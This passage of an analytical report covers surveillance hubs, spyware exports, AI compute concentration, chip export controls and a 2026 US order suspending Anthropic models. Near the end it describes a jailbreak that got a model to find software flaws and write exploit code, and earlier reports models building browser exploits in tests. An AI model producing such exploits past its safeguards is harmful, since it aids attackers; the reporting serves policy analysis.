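SpaceX's main argument for the merger is that data centres in orbit could run on nearly constant sunlight and avoid the shortage of electricity on the ground. It hopes to launch the first as early as 2028. Its long-term goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing power a year would require launching about a million tonnes annually, more than 400 times what it launched in 2025. If orbital data centres ever became cheaper than those on Earth, other AI developers might have to buy launches from SpaceX, a competitor, as satellite operators do now. For now, all of SpaceX's AI computing power is on the ground, and the company rents some of it to Anthropic, a rival developer.

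## Surveillance capacity

Rivalry between states produced the first spy satellites, but governments can want to watch their own people even without a foreign rival. The ability to watch other countries has become concentrated in a few places, mainly because of how commercial networks grew, while tools for watching individuals have spread to more than half of the world's governments. Domestic unrest explains some purchases of these tools, but researchers have hardly tested whether foreign rivalry does too.

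### How hubs form

Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while connecting them through a central exchange takes only 11,000. Newcomers tend to join the exchange with the most members, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. A few exchanges therefore end up carrying most of the traffic.

Companies build hubs to save money, but the states with authority over them gain a means of coercion. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways to use it:

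- **The panopticon effect:** the state collects information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell.
- **The chokepoint effect:** the state cuts others off from the hub, or penalises them for using it.

A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Without them, it may be able to watch traffic but not block it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term more narrowly, as using a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, secretly reading a rival's messages would count only if it helped in bargaining.

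The idea also fits older networks. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it planned to use that monopoly to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

### SWIFT and financial messages

Banks use SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that First National City Bank of New York (now Citibank) was developing. But SWIFT became a monopoly itself, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories by 2016.

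In 1992 the main international body against money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT complied, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia, within reach of American law. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in 2006. Some European politicians objected, but most EU governments quietly accepted it as long as the United States shared what it found.

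Cutting a country off from SWIFT took more cooperation. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure to allow sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The next month the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving the banks on its sanctions list. Iran made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks and won it in the 2015 agreement.

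After the United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened new sanctions, SWIFT again disconnected major Iranian banks, this time against the EU's wishes. Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if the EU had firmly opposed it. The events of 2018 suggest that the United States could by then pressure SWIFT, a Belgian company, into cutting off banks despite EU opposition.

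### Internet traffic

About 300 undersea cables carry 97% of the internet traffic between continents, and a few American companies store much of the world's data. Many early users had expected the internet to resist control because data could take any of countless routes. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70% of global web traffic passes through data centres in northern Virginia. That seems far too high, since most Chinese traffic never leaves China.

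The US National Security Agency (NSA) took advantage of this position. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us". Under its PRISM programme, the agency could compel American technology companies to hand over data about foreigners. Through "upstream collection", it copied data in bulk from the networks of telephone companies such as AT&T. It also tapped the links between Google's data centres without Google's knowledge.

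European governments spied too, but they could reach fewer hubs and relied heavily on what the United States chose to share. In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman describe a wider shift from spying on chosen targets to collecting data in bulk and searching it afterwards, which makes access to a hub more valuable.

Until 2019, the United States had seldom tried to cut anyone off from the internet. It had few legal means of forcing its technology companies to do so, and successive governments thought an open internet served American interests. That restraint may be weakening. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German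 product.

### Can other states avoid the hubs?

SWIFT and the internet became more centralised as they grew. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had instead expected networks to develop several competing hubs and to become more even as newcomers filled the gaps. Anne-Marie Slaughter saw a web with so many possible connections that power would come from working with others. Farrell and Newman were arguing against this more optimistic view of globalisation.

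But two networks are too few to show how often this happens, and Farrell and Newman present their cases only as a test of whether the theory is plausible. They point out that the oil market has many sellers and no single point of control. They also warn that states will look for ways around a hub if its owner abuses it.

Attempts to get around SWIFT have had limited success. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran that avoided American sanctions. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting the country off from SWIFT. The system kept domestic payments moving when the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, but it has attracted few foreign banks.

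Distrust affected satellite navigation much more, leading to three alternatives to GPS. A navigation receiver works just as well if nobody else uses the same satellites, while a bank needs its partners on the same network.

Businesses built the hubs for efficiency, and terrorism prompted the largest expansion of surveillance through them. Neither case shows that rivalry between states created the hubs, but rivalry explains some of the later cut-offs and most attempts to build alternatives. Those alternatives would make control less concentrated if they succeeded.

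### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The effect of domestic politics is easier to measure. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with records of nearly three million government contracts and identified purchases by police and other security agencies from facial recognition companies. They then tracked each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter.

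Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest, about 18 more incidents in a quarter, was followed by a 0.2-standard-deviation increase in contracts the next quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture.

Something else, such as rapid local growth, might cause both unrest and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. An equally large increase in this predicted unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Storms could also affect police budgets, but adjusting for local income and government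 revenue barely changed the result.

Facial recognition seems to help police curb protests. Good protest weather normally brings more unrest, but this effect was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. It was roughly half as large where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its margin of error reaches zero in the simplest version of the analysis. Police also didn't install the systems in random places.

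The companies also benefited. In the two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts didn't appear to lose business. Security contracts for political control therefore helped companies expand, but the study did not measure whether a few companies gained market share.

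These results provide little evidence about the effects of rivalry between states, because the study compares prefectures within the same quarter. That comparison removes the effects of anything that affects all of China at once, such as a new dispute with the United States or a national plan to lead the world in AI. Local unrest clearly led to some purchases, but foreign rivalry could still have raised purchases everywhere, for example through subsidies to AI companies.

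### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 deals (15%) and the United States 215 (13%). The HHI must lie between about 560 and 1,300, no matter how the other 34 exporting countries divide the rest. By this measure, the supply of surveillance AI is much less concentrated than that of nuclear weapons or satellite launch. The measure ignores the size of deals, but where prices are known, the typical Chinese and non-Chinese contracts were both worth about $22 million.

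The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, partly because they are richer. But compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern, and neither did American companies' refusals to sell, since a similar pattern existed before the first refusal in 2018.

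When unrest rose by one standard deviation, an autocracy or weak democracy became 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Mature democracies showed no such response, and autocracies did not buy more surveillance AI from the United States. Autocracies also bought more Chinese weapons when unrest rose, which suggests that the surveillance purchases were part of a broader effort to keep control.

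Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to have less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues don't claim the technology caused this, since a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Buyers of American systems showed a similar but less certain decline, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than which country sold the system.

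The buyers' motives therefore look largely domestic, but China's motives for selling are less clear. It may subsidise these exports to win influence away from the United States, though the data can't confirm or rule this out. If it does, great-power rivalry is helping to spread surveillance technology to more governments.

### How many governments have the tools

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published the best-known count of AI surveillance in 2019. He found it in use in at least 75 of 176 countries, and the figure rose to 97 of 179 in a 2022 update. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries in the first count and American companies 32. Part of the increase may come from better searching, and the count treats a country with a few smart cameras in one city the same as a country with a national system.

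Spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and can read its messages or turn on its microphone, has spread at least as widely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in April 2026 that about 100 countries had bought commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). This figure counts every country that has ever bought such software, so it can only rise, and some of those countries may have stopped using it. It also leaves out countries that only build their own. The targets have widened from journalists and dissidents to include bankers and wealthy executives, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

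Surveillance tools have fewer sellers than buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones since 2011. Of the 74, 44 were autocracies and 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Israel's defence ministry must approve exports of these tools, which gives it a veto over many purchases. In 2022 newspapers reported that Israel had refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, the best-known spyware, for fear of angering Russia.

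Suppliers can also withdraw their products. Paragon, a company founded in Israel, ended its contracts with Italy in 2025 after its spyware was found on the phones of activists and a journalist. Many of the hundred governments could lose access in the same way. They can usually find another seller, so this veto is weaker than the one over SWIFT.

Efforts to restrict the spyware trade have achieved little so far. The United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on common rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects governments that can't develop hacking tools themselves to "cling to the ability to purchase" them. It also criticises the idea of letting Greece, Italy and Singapore help write the rules while they use spyware on their own citizens. The superpowers could agree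 to limit nuclear weapons because both already had them and wanted to keep others out, whereas many of the governments discussing spyware buy it from others.

### Control over other states and over citizens

When more governments buy spyware, control can become less concentrated among states but more concentrated within them. Suppose only one government has a certain type of spyware, and 99 others then buy it. If each government counts equally, the HHI among states falls from 10,000 to 100. But the number of governments that can secretly read their citizens' messages rises from one to 100, and those citizens can't monitor their governments in the same way.

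How much control a government gains from surveillance tools depends on who can question their use. In 2022 the Greek opposition politician Nikos Androulakis discovered that someone had tried to infect his phone with Predator spyware. The government admitted that its intelligence service had tapped the phone by conventional means, but denied using Predator. Courts, journalists and parliament did not prevent the surveillance, but their scrutiny contributed to the resignations of the head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister.

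AI may also let a government monitor its population with fewer employees. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 residents, and a vast network of informers. In 2018 the police in one Chinese city signed a contract for a facial recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Stead and Hobbs see a danger in AI systems that replace officials, because fewer people are then in a position to refuse an order or leak a secret.

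## Computing power and frontier AI models

AI surveillance, like nearly every other use of AI, depends on specialised chips and the models that run on them. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power (*compute*), and their share has grown. The compute used by the companies that train the leading models is divided more evenly, and these companies overtake one another. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run a model that is not far behind the best.

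Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may be slowing, since Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has risen only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings equalled 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the normal level.

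### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. All five are *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Google alone held about 25%, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, chips that Google designs for itself, accounted for almost four million of that total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time.

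These figures imply an HHI of at least 1,150 for ownership, which is at least as concentrated as if about nine companies had equal shares. The HHI would be that low only if the other four hyperscalers had equal shares and every remaining owner was tiny.

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales:

1. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia and other designers have sold, mostly from their revenue and average prices.
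2. It divides Nvidia's sales among buyers. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each one buys. Microsoft's share was about 21% in 2024.
3. It checks the result against each buyer's total investment. Meta was investing so much in 2025 that its old share of Nvidia's sales, 11%, no longer looked plausible, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13%.
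4. It converts every chip into *H100-equivalents* by comparing how many simple calculations each can do per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3.

Each step adds uncertainty. The plausible range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The unit also ignores differences in memory and software, so two chips with the same score can perform quite differently. A chip that Nvidia has sold may also not be installed yet. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

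It is therefore more certain that the hyperscalers' share is large than that it has risen. Errors in the analysts' estimates could account for some of the increase, which was only eight percentage points in under two years. Nvidia also said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from other customers.

### Who uses the chips

Most hyperscalers rent out some of their chips, so the company using a chip often doesn't own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for five frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

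| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The HHI among these five is about 2,220, not far above the 2,000 it would be if they had equal shares. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

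This HHI is calculated as if only the five developers used AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, video and image generators, scientific models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, the five developers together would add only about 325 points to a worldwide HHI.

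That could change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world total. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could not keep up that pace much longer, because they would have run out of chips to rent from others and would have to wait for factories to make more.

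Anthropic has meanwhile been catching up with OpenAI in spending on computing power. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It finds that Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing power and related infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The two largest users could therefore become more equal while moving further ahead of everyone else.

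OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the use of an entire data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. SpaceX had already acquired the rival developer xAI.

Google and SpaceX could hold back a competitor that rents computing power from them by refusing to renew its contracts. The competitor can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, and Google and SpaceX would lose revenue by refusing. Owning chips would remove more of the risk, and Klein reports that the AI developers are themselves becoming hyperscalers.

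### Where the chips are

Most estimates put about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States, but they disagree about China by a factor of three.

| Period | What the estimate covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| End of 2025 | Leading AI chips, by the owner's home country | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
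| 2022 to 2026 | AI chips, by the country where they ended up | 72% | About 10% |

The May 2025 figures come from Epoch AI and are based on the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so a few large missing machines could shift the shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data, warns that the totals for China are lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public.

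The estimate by owner counts an American company's chips as American even if they are in Finland. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Adding 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to about 9%.

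That is close to the estimate by destination, which relies mainly on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. In the first half of 2026, 78% of new compute went to the United States, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

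China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. They also need more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts and puts China's share at 11%, about twice the share by computing power.

By destination, the HHI for countries is about 5,300 to 5,600, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The largest sites are distributed just as unevenly. Of more than 60 of the biggest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, only three were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

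A data centre's location shows which government could inspect it or switch it off, but not who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. Companies also choose sites for reasons that have little to do with rivalry between states. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of data centres and finds that speed matters most. Opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. A company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity if that lets it open a year sooner. Projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

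### Chip manufacture and export controls

Chip production is more concentrated than chip ownership, with chokepoints in design, manufacturing, equipment and memory. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that feed data to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

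Since October 2022 the United States has used these chokepoints against China. It restricts exports of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit equipment exports too. It can apply its restrictions to foreign manufacturers because they rely on American technology and customers.

The effect is clearest at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

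Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

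The processors are a longer-term problem. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, which takes more power. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

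Some chips reach China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a likely sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

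Washington can also loosen the controls. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, a think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times the number of chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

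So far, export controls have probably made compute more concentrated among states, but they have also given Huawei a protected market. Over the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some new ones. China built BeiDou after it came to distrust GPS, and it may eventually build a complete chip industry for the same reason, though that would take much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

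Export controls can't explain the whole American lead, because countries that could buy the chips have fallen behind too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to contain less computing power than one campus in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Europe fell behind because it built more slowly and lacked companies willing to spend so much. China has large technology companies, so the controls probably explain more of its gap.

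### How close the models are

The leading models are much closer in capability than the figures for chips suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. They give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

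Anthropic took the record even though it had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. So far, this looks more like leapfrogging than increasing dominance. A memo leaked from Google in 2023 predicted something similar, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against competitors.

Some developers also publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta used to lead this practice, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now do. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared the hacking ability of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, with that of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

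| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited far enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through the network as the best closed models, but it finished the attack far less often and never achieved the most serious result on the software flaws. It still scored 32% overall on the software test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary customers. The overall software score is imprecise because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

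Even a model that trails the leaders can be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers gave another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome.

Open-weight models spread control because the developer can't take back a downloaded copy. A developer can withdraw a rented model, as Anthropic did worldwide with its two most advanced models after a US government order in June 2026. But users also need the hardware to run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take 35 H100 chips just to hold in memory. Most people who want to use such a model will rent it from a company with a data centre, and that company can cut them off.

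Revenue is also much more concentrated than ability. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### What has happened to prices

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. Competition from open-weight models probably contributed, along with better chips and smaller, more efficient models.

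Competing at the frontier has become more expensive. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Small developers have to pay the higher price too, but with less revenue to cover it. Rivalry between the leaders can therefore make AI cheaper for customers while making it harder for new companies to catch up.

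### Rivalry, fixed costs, capital and policy

Competition between companies explains part of the concentration in ownership. The hyperscalers have been raising their total investment by about 70% a year. If the cost of competing had stayed the same, such a fast-growing market should have had room for more large owners. Instead, the top five owners' share rose. This is consistent with Sutton's model, in which competitors keep raising their spending to outdo one another, but data from two dates in one market can't confirm the model.

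Fixed costs also concentrate computing power. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company uses a thousand copies or a million, so it pays only for very large buyers. Google's own chips are the main reason it owns more compute than anyone else. It would have had this advantage over small companies even if it had no close rival.

Access to money also favours the largest firms. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can absorb short-term losses, and that those with cloud businesses profit from other developers' demand for compute. They earned much of their money from advertising, shopping and software before the AI race began. But outsiders with fast-growing revenue can also raise money. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

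Scholars disagree about whether the large firms earned their position. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) contends that these firms are using their power in older digital markets to shut competitors out of AI. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* that successful innovation creates large firms, so their size is not a sign of a problem. Google's chips fit both accounts. They are a technical achievement, and Google could afford to develop them because of its dominance in search advertising.

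Government policy is the clearest link between rivalry and concentration. The United States restricted chip exports because it saw China as a rival, and the restrictions reduced China's supply. The resulting concentration is among states, and it came from deliberate restrictions rather than from the build-up itself. The policy does little to explain why five companies own most of the chips outside China.

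### Would a financial bust help the largest firms?

Hyperscalers now spend most of their operating profits on investment that may never pay off. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1893, companies running about a quarter of US railway track went bankrupt, and J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many of them into larger systems.

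Competition could also concentrate control over AI, because the companies depend on such different sources of money. Microsoft and Google could fund their AI work from their other businesses for years. A developer that relies on investors to pay for its computing power might have to sell itself to the company that supplies it.

A bust could also favour cheaper models. Investors would stop paying for ever larger training runs, customers would look for savings, and unused chips would become cheap to rent. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that open-weight models could be the useful "stranded assets" a crash leaves behind, much as bankrupt railways left tracks. This seems unlikely without government support, because today's infrastructure owners are better placed than the railways were to keep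 the gains for themselves.

Fewer companies could own the chips while more people use models that cost little or nothing. Wheeler's prediction seems more likely to hold for chips, since the hyperscalers already own most of them and have the money to buy more. The case for cheap models depends on someone continuing to train them. Unlike railway track, which lasts for decades, an AI model can fall behind within a year, and a crash might end the funding for new models.

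## Government control over AI companies

American companies own most of the world's AI chips and develop the most capable models, but they need their government's permission to export some of what they make. In June 2026 a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide. The department lifted its order 18 days later. Officials had gained a veto over a private company's technology because of security fears, but the government did not take possession of the models and relied on companies to find and fix the flaw that worried it.

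### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defending computer systems. The government then acted in three steps:

1. **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.
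2. **26 June:** Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", but only for Mythos. They numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
3. **30 June:** Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

The trigger was a *jailbreak* for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A senior official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos's hacking abilities,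 but that report rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The Amazon researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including a much weaker one of its own, could write the same code. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged the government to lift the order, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the shutdown had taken a useful tool away from defenders.

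During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate, but the government's letter gave too little technical detail for outsiders to check either side's account.

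### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get an export licence, without first consulting the public, as it has done with Nvidia's chips.

The order applied this law to the use of a running model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's trained parameters stay on the company's computers.

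Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. The order's scope was also unusual, because it covered British hospitals even though one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

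The department could argue that giving people access to a model eventually gives them the model itself, because a developer can collect huge numbers of its answers and use them to train another model, a method called *distillation*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. Rozenshtein thinks the department had at least a plausible case, especially for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

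A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit ended without a ruling, so the department could try the same method again.

### Punishment, voluntary review and self-policing

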